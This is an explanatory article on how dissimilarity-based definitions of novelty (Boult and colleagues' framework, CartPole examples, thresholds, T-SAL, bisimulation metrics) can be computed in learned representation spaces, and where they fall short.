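# Computing dissimilarity-based definitions of novelty in learned representation spaces

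## What do the dissimilarity-based definitions of novelty say?

Novelty detection is the problem of deciding whether an input is new to a system. A program trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will label a fox as one or the other unless it can detect that foxes were not in its training data. Machine-learning researchers have worked on versions of this problem for decades without agreeing on what "new" means. Their names for it include anomaly detection, open set recognition and out-of-distribution detection (deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data).

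This problem affects current AI agents. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that type commands into a terminal. They took tasks with a known solution and changed one condition in the software environment while keeping the goal the same. In one case, a strategy relied on writing a file to a certain directory, and they made that directory read-only. On one of their task sets, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, and GPT-5.5's from 97.0% to 74.5%.

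Singh and colleagues call a change a novelty when it invalidates an assumption behind a strategy that used to work. This definition suits an agent with a plan but is less useful for a single photograph, where there may be no strategy. It also gives no measure of how new something is.

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a 2021 conference paper by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, defines a state as novel when it differs enough from everything that came before. The framework came out of SAIL-ON, a four-year programme on novelty that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2019. Boult and Scheirer later edited a book of the programme's results, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2024).

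Boult and colleagues' framework gives a theory of novelty once someone specifies a world, a sensor, a task, functions for comparing states, and thresholds, and there are infinitely many such theories for any given task. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of research on recognising human actions in video, objects that this "offers no concrete suggestion to a practitioner". Each theory is also implicit. It includes a test for whether a given state is novel but no method for producing novel states, much as an equation f(x, y) = 0 lets you check whether a point lies on a curve without drawing the curve. Boult and colleagues prefer implicit theories because a method that could generate every novelty would amount to a closed world, in which nothing is really unforeseen.

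### States, experience and the rule

The world state, $w_t$, is the condition at time *t* of the part of the world that matters to the task, including anything that no sensor records. The running example in the 2021 paper is CartPole, a small simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Its world state includes the cart's position, the pole's angle, and quantities such as the strength of gravity (normally 9.8), the length of the pole (1.0) and the force of a push (10.0).

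The agent never has direct access to the world state. A perceptual operator, P, which covers the sensing and any processing outside the agent, turns the world state into an observation, $x_t = P(w_t)$. In CartPole, the observation consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Gravity is part of the world state but not the observation, so an agent could only infer a change in gravity from how those four values change.

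Experience is the record of states met so far, $E_t = \{w_1, \dots, w_t\}$. Boult and colleagues call it the experience tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers) and say it is "not about what the agent 'remembers'", so an agent's experience is the same whether it has no memory or stores everything. The record consists of world states, which the agent cannot access. Only an oracle, meaning an evaluator with access to the true world states and the true dissimilarity function, can consult it.

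Then come the functions that do the comparing. A dissimilarity function takes two states and returns a non-negative number for how different they are for the task. There are two of them, $D_w$ for the world and $D_o$ for observations. Both take a pair of world states as input, but $D_o$ has to put them through the perceptual operator before it compares them. Each has its own threshold, $\delta_w$ or $\delta_o$, which depends on the task and on what the user needs. The rule has the same form for both:

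$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D(w, \check{w}) > \delta$$

The new state, $\check{w}$, counts as novel if its smallest dissimilarity to any state in the experience exceeds delta.

Because novelty is measured by the minimum dissimilarity to the record, one close match is enough to make a state ordinary, however much it differs from the rest of the record. A state that occurred once by accident counts as much as one that occurred every day. Frequencies matter only if the description of the world includes them, which the definitions allow. A shift in how often familiar things occur can then itself be a novelty.

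*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same work, takes the minimum dissimilarity over $E_t$, which includes the current state. Any sensible dissimilarity function gives zero for a state compared with itself, so, read literally, the definition means that the agent's current state could never be novel. The conference paper avoids this problem by ending the record at *t* − 1.

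With D and delta held fixed, more experience can only lower the minimum. A state can therefore stop being novel and cannot become novel again. (This is not guaranteed if D itself depends on the experience, which the framework permits as an option.)

*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) simplifies the framework further. It keeps a space of states, a dissimilarity measure and a record of observations, and treats the world, sensor and agent as separate instances of this structure. A threshold turns the measure into a yes-or-no function, and "novel" then means outside the known set at that moment.

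### World, observation and agent novelty

The clearest examples come from handwriting. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) works out the definitions for software that reads photographed pages.

World novelty is defined by the rule with $D_w$ and $\delta_w$. For example, a page is novel in this sense if its writer appears nowhere in the record. In principle only the oracle can establish world novelty, but in an experiment the labels on the data serve as the oracle.

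Observation novelty applies the rule with $D_o$ and $\delta_o$. The photograph of the page has to differ enough from every earlier photograph, for example because its letters slant in a new way. If the camera did not record the difference, there is no observation novelty.

The 2021 definition of agent novelty contains no dissimilarity function. An input is an agent novelty when the agent cannot match it to any of its internal states, or puts it in a state reserved for new things. For example, an unfamiliar character is an agent novelty for a transcription program that reports it as "unknown", but not for one that confidently reads it as an "e", because a wrong match still counts as a match. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) later gave the agent its own dissimilarity functions and a threshold $\delta_a$ in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*. They also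 criticized the original framework for merely declaring its thresholds.

All three kinds of novelty can occur together, but some can also occur without the others. Suppose a second cart and pole stand out of the sensors' range, with no effect on the first pair, and someone changes the hidden pole. The world dissimilarity is above zero, so with a low enough threshold the change is a world novelty, but the observation dissimilarity is zero. Boult and colleagues call this imperceptible novelty. The agent would need another sensor to detect it, however good its software. In the handwriting case, the microscopic composition of the paper is imperceptible in the same way because a camera cannot record it.

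An observation can also be novel when the scene is not, as when a transmission glitch corrupts the picture of an unchanged scene that the camera has shown many times. The conference paper includes the settings of the perceptual operator in the world state, so strictly speaking the glitch changes the world state too. This case is therefore a faux novelty only if $D_w$ is written to ignore the state of the equipment.

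None of these definitions includes harm, which the framework measures separately as regret, meaning how much worse an action turned out than the best available one. In CartPole, moderate changes to gravity count as novelties under the rule, yet they hardly affect the performance of a near-optimal agent that keeps assuming the old value. Under the definition that Singh and colleagues use, a change that left the old strategy working would not be a novelty. Both approaches treat novelty as relative to a task, but they differ on whether a harmless difference should count. This matters for computing novelty because measuring difference and measuring damage require different data.

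### Why a dissimilarity and not a distance

It would be natural to call D a distance. Mathematicians reserve that word, or "metric", for functions that meet four conditions for every x, y and z:

1. Non-negativity: d(x, y) ≥ 0.
2. Identity: d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same.
3. Symmetry: d(x, y) = d(y, x).
4. The triangle inequality: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

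Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues (2013), in *Good Recognition is Non-Metric*, name the functions that meet only some of the conditions for a metric. A pseudometric lacks some or all of the identity condition, a quasimetric lacks symmetry, and a semimetric lacks the triangle inequality. Boult and colleagues require only the first condition because, they say, human perception does not behave like a metric. They cite that paper and Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) as support.

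Their CartPole example gives further reasons why a dissimilarity function need not be a metric. Two runs that begin with the pole at slightly different angles start in different states, but nobody would want to call the second run novel for that reason. Their function deliberately gives such a pair a dissimilarity of zero, which violates the identity property. The function need not be symmetric either, because it measures how badly an agent that is optimal in the first world would predict events in the second. Swapping the worlds changes which agent makes the predictions, so the dissimilarity can change.

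Cosine similarity, a common way of comparing the outputs of neural networks, violates the triangle inequality. It treats each list of numbers as an arrow and returns the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Scheirer and colleagues point out that it satisfies only one of the four conditions, symmetry. Subtracting it from 1, so that a larger number means a greater difference, removes the negative values, but the result still violates the triangle inequality. For example, suppose three arrows point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The first and second are 0.29 apart by this measure, and so are the second and third. Those two distances add up to 0.59 after rounding, which is less than the distance of 1 between the first and third.

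Nearest-neighbour classification labels an input by its closest stored example. With any metric, its error rate is guaranteed to settle at no more than twice the lowest achievable rate as independent data accumulate without limit. Scheirer and colleagues note that this guarantee no longer holds without the identity condition.

The novelty rule doesn't require any of the four assumptions, since it only finds the smallest dissimilarity and compares it with delta. But because it uses one threshold for every pair of states, it does assume that a dissimilarity of, say, 3 means the same wherever it occurs, which is not on the list.

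### Encoders and learned representation spaces

CartPole's state consists of a few meaningful numbers, whereas a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 pixel values. A distance formula can be applied to two such lists, but the result is a poor guide to what the photographs show, because moving the camera slightly changes many of the values even though the scene is the same.

The usual remedy is a neural network, a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable constants, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the constants over many examples until the final output suits some purpose, such as naming the object in a picture. An encoder is a trained network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's feature vector, which is often taken from a layer before the final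 output. The space in which an encoder's feature vectors lie is a learned representation space. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes a layer as a map from an input x to a vector h(x) of *d* numbers, with the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) formula giving a distance between any two such vectors.

Google's introductory page *Embeddings* (an embedding is another word for such a vector) illustrates the idea by scoring dishes on how much they resemble a sandwich and how much they resemble a dessert. Apple strudel sits at (0.5, 0.3) and a hot dog at (0.2, −0.5). They are only 0.3 apart on the sandwich scale, but 0.85 apart when both coordinates are used, which is closer to how different most people would consider them. Real encoders use hundreds of coordinates, few of which have a meaning that anyone can name. The positions also depend on what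 the model is trained to do. In Google's example, cereal and breakfast sausage would be close together in a model that suggests dishes by time of day, but far apart in one that separates vegetarian food from the rest.

Putting feature vectors into the rule gives a test that a computer can run on images:

$$\min_{i} \lVert h(x_i) - h(x) \rVert > \delta$$

Here the $x_i$ are stored observations and $x$ is the new one. This only approximates the definition of observation novelty. The true $D_o$ belongs to the oracle, and Boult and colleagues say that an agent can at best try to learn it from data or follow fixed rules that approximate it. Agents also rarely store all their inputs, so the minimum is taken over a sample of their experience.

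The encoder can also be treated as part of either the perceptual operator or the agent. The handwriting paper lets the perceptual operator include feature extraction, in which case the feature vector is the observation. If the encoder is part of the agent, the same calculation describes the agent's own response and so estimates a different kind of novelty.

### A worked example

In this example, a cart's state consists of two numbers, its position in metres and the angle of its pole in degrees. The experience contains the states A = (0.0, 1), B = (0.5, 3) and C = (1.0, 2). The dissimilarity is Euclidean distance, and the threshold is 1.5.

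A new state, N = (2.0, 2), arrives. Its distance is √(2.0² + 1²) = 2.24 from A, 1.80 from B, and 1.00 from C. The minimum, 1.00, is below 1.5, so N is not novel.

If we record the position in centimetres instead, N becomes (200, 2) and C becomes (100, 2), so the distance between them is 100. The other two points are further from N, so the minimum distance is 100 and N is novel, even though the cart has not moved.

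Changing the threshold along with the unit would work if position were the only coordinate, but it fails here. We can see why with a second new state, M = (1.0, 5), where the cart is in a familiar place and the pole leans further than before.

| Stored state | N, in metres | N, in centimetres | M, in metres | M, in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.24 | 200.00 | 4.12 | 100.08 |
| B | 1.80 | 150.00 | 2.06 | 50.04 |
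| C | 1.00 | 100.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 100.00 | 2.06 | 3.00 |

In metres, M is novel and N is not. In centimetres, delta must be at least 100 to keep N ordinary, but M's minimum dissimilarity is only 3, so M becomes ordinary too. A delta below 3 makes both states novel. No value of delta restores the original classification, because the change of unit has reversed which state has the larger minimum dissimilarity.

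Boult and colleagues themselves object that plain Euclidean distance depends on the variables' units and ignores how much each variable matters to the outcome of the task. Dividing each coordinate by its typical spread in the stored data would remove the dependence on units. But that spread would then determine how many degrees of lean count as much as one metre of travel, and it may have little to do with keeping a pole upright. The coordinates of feature vectors have no physical units, but they still have relative scales, which are a by-product of the task the encoder was trained on.

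## What do the definitions leave unspecified, and is that a fault?

The cart example could be worked out because it came with a distance, a threshold and a complete list of stored states. Boult and colleagues' definitions supply none of these. The *SMART-Vision* survey is right that this gives practitioners little guidance, but "cannot be computed" can refer to several problems, some easier to fix than others.

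### Four senses of "not computable"

A definition can fail to be computable because something in it is:

1. Unspecified. It refers to a function that nobody has written down. "Far from everything seen before" is no use to a programmer until someone decides how to measure "far".
2. Hidden. The function exists, but whoever has to evaluate it cannot see its inputs. An agent that observes only positions and angles cannot plug the strength of gravity into a formula.
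3. Uncomputable. The function and its inputs are available, but no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The length of the shortest program that prints a given string is a standard example.
4. Too expensive. An algorithm exists, but it takes too much time or memory.

Finishing the definition only helps with the unspecified parts. The other problems call for better access to the world, an approximation or a faster method. The parts of the framework sort as follows:

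| Part of the framework | Obstacle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| World, task, perceptual operator | Unspecified | Each application has to supply its own |
| Experience | Hidden | It consists of world states |
| World dissimilarity, $D_w$ | Unspecified, then hidden | Someone must choose it, and it takes world states as input |
| Observation dissimilarity, $D_o$ | Unspecified, then usually hidden | The true function belongs to the oracle |
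| Thresholds, $\delta_w$ and $\delta_o$ | Unspecified | They depend on the task and the user |
| Minimum over the experience | Too expensive | It takes one comparison per stored state |
| Regret | Unspecified, partly hidden | It needs a measure of loss and the best available action |
| Agent novelty | None | The agent's own program produces the answer |

Agent novelty is easy to compute because an input qualifies whenever the agent reports it as new. If an agent reports every input as new, then every input is an agent novelty.

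The table does not include "uncomputable" because the experience is finite at any moment, so a computer can find the minimum if it can compute D for each pair of states. It could still fail if D were uncomputable. In their preprint, Boult and colleagues allow D to be an information-theoretic measure, and some of these measures rely on the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which is uncomputable.

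The amount of computation is a more common problem. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 2.6 million frames in a day, and comparing each frame with every earlier one requires about 3.4 trillion comparisons. Many exact search methods avoid most of these comparisons by using the triangle inequality to rule out distant items. The framework does not require D to satisfy the triangle inequality, so these methods may give wrong answers.

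### The authors' own criticism

Terrance Boult and Lawrence Holder helped write both the original framework and the 2022 CartPole3D paper. In the later paper, Boult and colleagues write that the original authors "simply declare thresholds for dissimilarity" without meaningfully discussing how to estimate them. They say the framework's model is neither operational nor precise and ignored uncertainty. They also call its CartPole method, which compared each new state with every training state, "computationally impractical".

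The complaint about uncertainty matters because dissimilarities vary even when nothing new has happened. In the simulator, the agent's predictions were always slightly off because it could not recreate a state exactly. A threshold chosen without measuring this ordinary variation could cause constant false alarms or miss every novelty.

The remark about precision comes from a passage on nuisance novelty. The original framework defines this as a novelty for which the world regret and the observation regret "significantly disagree", but it doesn't specify how large a disagreement is significant. The 2022 version measures an agent's regret as the share of time the agent fails to keep the pole balanced. A novelty is a nuisance if the agent's regret stays within two standard deviations of a baseline agent's average in the normal world, while the world regret moves more than two standard deviations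 from its own normal average.

The number two is declared, just as the original delta was. But it counts multiples of a measured variation, so it would not be affected by the change from metres to centimetres that caused the problem in the cart example. The paper derives the agent's novelty threshold $\delta_a$ similarly, from a chosen probability and the dissimilarities recorded in normal operation.

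These changes do not address the hidden parts. In the 2022 evaluation, the team that defined the world and observation dissimilarities deliberately hid them from the team that built the agent. The builders used 64 measures of their own instead. They later suspected that they had misjudged what the evaluators meant by "interaction", a category in which the agent detected about 1% of the changes.

### Describing the change instead of the experience

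A different objection is that novelty should not depend on experience at all. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, argue that two agents cannot be compared on the "same" novelty unless their prior experiences are identical. If one agent trained in windy conditions and another in still air, a gust is novel only to the second, so testing both with gusts would not compare how well they handle novelty.

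*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) accepts this relativity and calls novelty "an agent-specific concept". Under its definition, which is much like Boult and colleagues', an instance is novel if its novelty score reaches a threshold and it can be given a new class. Both definitions leave the scoring function to the application.

Molineaux and colleagues instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, whether or not any agent has encountered either. They describe environments in a formal language called T-SAL (Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language), which borrows heavily from languages for writing planning problems. A T-SAL environment consists of a domain and a scenario generator. The domain lists the types of object and the actions, events and processes that can change them. The scenario generator gives a probability distribution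 over starting states and a formula for scoring performance.

A novelty is then a sequence of edits to this description. The paper defines 30 kinds of edit to the domain (R-transformations) and a handful of edits to the scenario generator (T-transformations). One of its CartPole examples adds an effect to the "push" action that subtracts the force of each push from a budget. To make the budget limit the agent, a tester could add a precondition that allows a push only while some of the budget remains. Anyone with the original description and the list of edits can reproduce the new environment exactly. Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues point out in *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation* that without a common language, researchers need domain-specific processes to modify each test bed.

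T-SAL can also sort novelties into categories. The SAIL-ON programme used a hierarchy of eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events (listed by Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023, in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*). *NovPhy* (2023), a test bed for physical reasoning, describes Boult and colleagues' framework but uses the hierarchy for its own novelties. However, the levels were defined only informally, and Molineaux and colleagues report that different groups applied them by different standards.

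For each level, they therefore wrote a test that a program can run. For an object novelty, the edits must add a type of object, add a property or relation of objects, or change how such a property is distributed at the start. The addition must also be relevant, for example by appearing in a condition that governs an action, event or process. Giving the carts a colour would not count if nothing in the domain depended on colour.

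This test avoids all four obstacles because it only has to search a finite list of edits and a finite description. But someone must first write that description, which is feasible for a simulator but not for a street scene. The test also does not measure how large a change is or establish whether an agent could notice it. Molineaux and colleagues admit that the same change can be written in T-SAL in different ways, which leaves more "wiggle room" in the categories than their earlier scheme did. Their results therefore depend on the choice of description, much as Boult and colleagues' depend on the choice of D.

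Their objection also applies only to some choices of D, not to the framework as a whole. World novelty depends on a record of world states, not on how an agent represents them, so evaluators can make a comparison fair by giving every agent the same record. This is harder when agents act, since their actions affect which states they encounter, but a suitable D can remove the difference. For example, the CartPole function gives zero dissimilarity to any two states of the same world, so all agents trained only in that world have equivalent records, whichever states they visited.

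Singh and colleagues define novelty relative to a strategy but can still compare agents. Their software, AGNI, uses a language model to list the assumptions behind successful attempts at a task. It keeps a change that breaks one of these assumptions only if the original reference solution then fails and a revised one succeeds. Every model then attempts the same 345 pairs of original and changed tasks.

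This replaces the dissimilarity function and threshold with running a program and checking whether it passes. It requires an environment that can be copied and a task that can be graded automatically. The same change is not equally novel to all the models, because some may never have relied on the assumption it breaks.

### Novelty as the failure of every known hypothesis

Prijatelj and colleagues (2025) ask when an algorithm can decide whether observations are novel. They add a set of hypotheses to their simplified version of the framework. Each hypothesis is a program that could have generated the observations, given a source of random numbers. An indicator function returns 1 if the observations belong to a known hypothesis and 0 if they belong to none, in which case they are novel relative to the set of hypotheses.

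In the simplest case, the hypotheses are strings of bits and the agent observes a string directly. Suppose the known strings are 0010, 0111 and 1100, and the new one is 0101. The first bit, 0, rules out 1100. The second bit, 1, rules out 0010, and the third bit, 0, rules out 0111. Three bits are therefore enough to show that the new string is novel. Confirming that 0111 is known would take all four, because the last bit could still differ.

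If the set of known strings is finite, this procedure always halts on a new string, since the new string differs from each known one at some finite position, but it runs forever on an endless string that matches a known one, because there is always another bit to check. If there are infinitely many known strings, the program can dismiss many of them at once when the list is sorted, but it can keep checking forever when the list is unsorted.

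For some other sets, a program can list all the members, but no program can recognise every non-member. With such a set, the procedure eventually confirms any familiar string but may search forever when given a new one, never classifying it as novel.

Exact matching does not work on noisy sensor data, and no finite number of observations can identify a random process with certainty. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore introduce a probability *p* for accepting a hypothesis, a probability *q* for rejecting all of them, and a tolerated error. They prove that, with finitely many hypotheses and *q* above zero, the average number of observations needed to reject them all is finite. The proof assumes that the processes are stationary, meaning that their statistics do not change over time, and ergodic, meaning that one long run is enough to reveal those statistics.

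The 2022 CartPole3D tests introduced novelty by changing the world partway through a test, so that world was not stationary. The theorem could apply to the observations from after the change, but the agent would first have to know when the change happened.

Rejecting every hypothesis also requires more than ordinary Bayesian learning, which only divides probability among the known hypotheses. A Bayesian learner can become confident in the best of them even when all are wrong. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore also compare the frequencies in the data with those that each hypothesis predicts. This check needs a warm-up period because after one toss of a fair coin, the share of heads is either 0% or 100%, which would wrongly suggest that the coin is unfair.

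The theory takes as given the dissimilarity measure, a way to encode hypotheses and observations as comparable strings, the set of hypotheses, *p*, *q* and the tolerated error. Prijatelj and colleagues acknowledge that how improbable the data must be before one rejects a hypothesis is a subjective decision. Their theory covers recognising that every hypothesis has failed, but not learning a new one. To apply it to street video, someone would need a finite list of programs that together generate all ordinary street video with the right probabilities. Getting this list is the hard part. Given such a list, the theory shows when novelty can be computed from it.

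### How far the replies succeed

Boult and colleagues' main reply is that the framework is a template for many theories. The preface to their 2024 book calls for "a theory matched to a specific domain". The book's six domain chapters cover two versions of CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and the game Monopoly, and each defines its own dissimilarity and regret functions.

The definitions can reasonably leave the dissimilarity D unspecified, since the mathematical definition of a metric does not say which metric to use either. But the four conditions on a metric exclude most functions and lead to useful guarantees, whereas the framework only requires D to be non-negative and lets it depend on the experience.

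The rule has so few conditions that any labelling of states can be made to fit it. If D is 1 when the desired label for the new state is "novel" and 0 otherwise, and delta is 0.5, the rule reproduces the labels once at least one state has been recorded. Two teams could therefore disagree about every state while both following the framework.

The framework does restrict observation novelty, because $D_o$ has to work through the perceptual operator. For a given record and sensor, two possible new states that would produce the same observation must get the same verdict, whatever function someone chooses for $D_o$. This is a useful result about the limits of sensing.

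Another reply is that an implicit definition doesn't need a procedure for generating examples. That is true, but neither the *SMART-Vision* survey nor the 2022 paper asked for one. Someone who has the equation of a curve can immediately check whether a point lies on it, whereas a user of the framework first has to invent the equation.

Boult and colleagues aimed their argument about closed worlds at Pat Langley's 2020 proposal to describe novelty through transformations of the environment. The same argument would apply to T-SAL, which allows infinitely many novelties but builds them all from a list of edit types.

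However, the implicit framework also begins with a list of the quantities that make up a world state. It can classify a state that nobody foresaw, but only by those quantities. If the designers of a CartPole theory leave out air resistance, $D_w$ can reflect a change in it only through its effects on the quantities they included. The preprint itself warns against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task.

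The hidden parts are not a fault in the definition of world novelty, because it gives evaluators a standard for marking an agent's answers. As Boult and colleagues admit, an agent will not have the true $D_o$ either, but in some cases this is only because testers by convention do not provide it. If $D_o$ compares two observations directly, an evaluator could give the agent the formula, and the agent would only need to store its observations. This would not be enough in the CartPole example, because computing $D_o$ involves simulating both worlds, including quantities the agent cannot see.

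The strongest criticism is that the definitions don't specify how to set the thresholds. Boult and colleagues say that delta depends on what the user needs, but users don't think about their needs in units of D. A user might be able to give an acceptable false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-novel inputs that the system declares novel. Converting that rate into a value of delta requires data on how much dissimilarity varies when nothing new is happening, and the original framework gives no method for the conversion. Supplying D does not solve this problem. With images, the encoder also sets the scale of the dissimilarities, so a delta chosen for one encoder may be meaningless for another.

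## How is dissimilarity computed when the full state of the world is known?

CartPole removes most of these obstacles because nothing is hidden from the evaluator, who can read all of the simulation's constants and calculate the result of any push.

Boult and colleagues reject the Euclidean distance between world states because it depends on units and gives every variable the same weight. By this measure, adding 1 to the strength of gravity (9.8) is as large a change as adding 1 to the mass of the cart (1.0). But stronger gravity does not turn a pole that stands exactly upright, whereas doubling the cart's mass roughly halves the speed it gains from a push.

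### Comparing what happens next

Boult and colleagues compare the consequences of an action instead. To measure how far a world $\check{w}$ differs from a familiar world $w$, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Take an agent that acts optimally in $w$ and run it in $\check{w}$. Record each observation, $\check{x}_t$, and the push that the agent chooses, $a^*_t$.
2. For each recorded observation, copy both worlds and overwrite the four observed values with $\check{x}_t$. Leave the hidden constants, such as gravity, as they were. The function M does this.
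3. Apply the same push to both copies and let the simulator, T, advance by one step of 0.02 seconds.
4. Observe both results, subtract one from the other and square the difference.
5. Average over all the steps and over many starting states.

As a formula, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average:

$$D_o(w, \check{w}) = \mathbb{E}_{\check{x}_0,t}\big[P(T(M(w,\check{x}_t),a^*_t)) - P(T(M(\check{w},\check{x}_t),a^*_t))\big]^2$$

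The result is the average squared error of an agent that keeps predicting with the old world's physics after the world has changed. Both copies start from the same observation, so the pole's starting position makes no difference. If the constants also agree, the dissimilarity is exactly zero. Prediction error also serves as a novelty signal for agents that have to learn their model of the world.

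The order of the worlds doesn't matter for a single step from a given state with a given push, because squaring removes the sign. The asymmetry comes from the averaging, since swapping the worlds changes which agent chooses the pushes and which world produces the observations.

The measure needs a reference agent because a hidden constant affects some states more than others. Suppose gravity doubles. If the pole is upright and motionless, the predicted next state is the same in both worlds. If the pole is motionless but leaning by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the squared difference after one step is 0.00025, and at 0.2 radians it is 0.0039, about 16 times as much. The same change in gravity will therefore produce a smaller dissimilarity with a skilled agent that keeps the pole nearly vertical than with a clumsy one. Boult and colleagues allow an arbitrary reference agent when no optimal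 one is available, but caution that the measure then depends on the choice.

### One step by hand

Facebook's *Source code for mtenv.envs.control.cartpole* contains the standard equations of motion. The cart has a mass of 1.0 and the pole a mass $m_p$ of 0.1, for a total *m* of 1.1, and ℓ is half the pole's length, 0.5. If everything is at rest and the pole is upright, a push of force F to the right produces these accelerations of the pole's angle and the cart:

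$$\ddot{\theta} = -\frac{F/m}{\ell\,(4/3 - m_p/m)}, \qquad \ddot{x} = \frac{F}{m} - \frac{m_p\,\ell\,\ddot{\theta}}{m}$$

Multiplying by 0.02 seconds gives the velocities after one step. The position and angle are still zero because the simulator updates them using the old velocities.

| Observed value | Push of 10 | Push of 12 | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart velocity (metres per second) | 0.1951 | 0.2341 | 0.0390 |
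| Pole angular velocity (radians per second) | −0.2927 | −0.3512 | 0.0585 |

The squares of the differences add up to 0.0049. If we record angles in degrees, the second difference becomes 3.35 degrees per second, and the sum becomes 11.25. Both units are commonly used for CartPole. The simulator works in radians, Boult and colleagues state the pole's limits in degrees, and the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation lists both.

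A threshold chosen for radians therefore has to change if the angles are in degrees but, as with the switch from metres to centimetres, rescaling it is not enough. In radians, the cart's velocity accounts for 31% of the total, and in degrees for about 0.01%. This can reverse the order of two changes, as in the following comparison with the standard world, again after one step from rest with a push to the right:

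| Change | Dissimilarity, in radians | Dissimilarity, in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Push of 11.5 instead of 10 | 0.0028 | 6.33 |
| Pole 1.2 long instead of 1.0, same mass | 0.0024 | 7.81 |

In radians, a threshold of 0.0026 makes the stronger push novel and the longer pole ordinary. No threshold in degrees can do that.

Boult and colleagues write that their measure "implicitly normalizes" for how the variables affect the evolution of the world. This is true of hidden constants such as gravity, which could be in feet or metres per second squared as long as the simulator handles it correctly, because only gravity's effects enter $D_o$. But the observed values keep their units.

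The problem is worse for world dissimilarity, $D_w$, which Boult and colleagues define in the same way but without the perceptual operator. Their definition, read literally, compares the complete next states, including the constants. The push forces of 10 and 12 then contribute a squared difference of 4, about 800 times the contribution from the motion, so $D_w$ would be almost entirely the Euclidean distance they set out to avoid.

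They don't give a threshold for CartPole, and classify its novelties by checking only whether the dissimilarity is above zero. This avoids the problem with units, since zero is the same in radians and degrees, and it works in a simulator without noise. But it counts any change that has an effect as a novelty, however slight. It also fails once predictions are slightly off in the normal world, as Boult and colleagues found in CartPole3D.

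### What the measure detected

Boult and colleagues tested the measure by varying two constants, the force of a push and a steady sideways force on the cart (normally zero). They averaged over 20 starting states. The reference agent was only nearly optimal. It simulated a push in each direction and picked the one that brought the pole closer to vertical, ignoring the cart's position and velocity. For both constants, the dissimilarity increased with the gap between the true value and the value the agent assumed.

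A wrong assumption about the push force didn't affect performance except at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past its limit. A wrong assumption about the sideways force made the agent worse at balancing, and more so as the difference between the assumed and actual force grew. Boult and colleagues explain that a sideways force changes which way the agent should push. A moderately stronger push usually leaves the right direction unchanged, so the agent can still balance the pole when its predictions are poor.

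The calculation depends on M, the function that puts a world into any given observed state without changing its constants. In CartPole, M overwrites four numbers. If the observations were photographs of a street, applying M would mean arranging a second street, with different friction for example, until it produced the same photograph. Encoding the photograph as a feature vector does not help, because the vector includes neither the friction nor a rule for what happens after an action.

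### Measuring differences in reward

Bisimulation metrics, from the theory of reinforcement learning, avoid the reference agent. They apply to Markov decision processes, which are worlds described by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state *s* in one world and a state *s′* in another as

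$$d(s,s') = \max_a \big\{ |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\, W(P_1(\cdot|s,a), P_2(\cdot|s',a); d) \big\}$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probability distributions over next states. For each action *a*, the formula adds the difference in immediate reward to the distance between these distributions. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later differences count for less. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible next state, as in CartPole, W is the distance *d* between the two next states.

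Since *d* appears on both sides, a program sets it to zero everywhere and then recalculates it repeatedly. After *n* rounds, the error is at most $\gamma^n \bar{R}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar{R}$ is the largest difference in immediate reward. If γ is 0.99 and $\bar{R}$ is 1, distances can be as large as 100, and it takes 459 rounds to guarantee an error below 1.

Tao and colleagues prove that this distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality across worlds. They also prove that it is at least as large as the difference between the best total rewards achievable from the two states. The distance is measured in units of reward, so expressing angles in degrees instead of radians would not change it.

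However, a large distance does not imply a large difference in achievable reward, because the maximum covers every action, including ones that no sensible agent would take. An agent that always pushed right would drop the pole sooner with a force of 12 than with 10, which can make the distance positive even if a good agent does equally well in both worlds. Two states of the same world can also be far apart, for example if the pole is upright in one and about to fall in the other. Comparing each state only with its counterpart in the other world avoids this.

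The metric also takes a lot of computation. If we divide each of CartPole's four observed values into ten intervals, each world has 10,000 states, and there are 100 million pairs to update in every round. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) describes a method that was faster than these repeated updates in experiments. That method still requires complete tables of probabilities and rewards, which an encoder trained on images does not provide.

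### Counting edits to a model

In *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021), Joshua Alspector, who helped write the original framework, suggests measuring how much an agent's model of the world has to change. The paper treats what the agent knows before and after adapting to a novelty as two programs. The more editing it takes to turn the first into the second, the harder the novelty is to adapt to.

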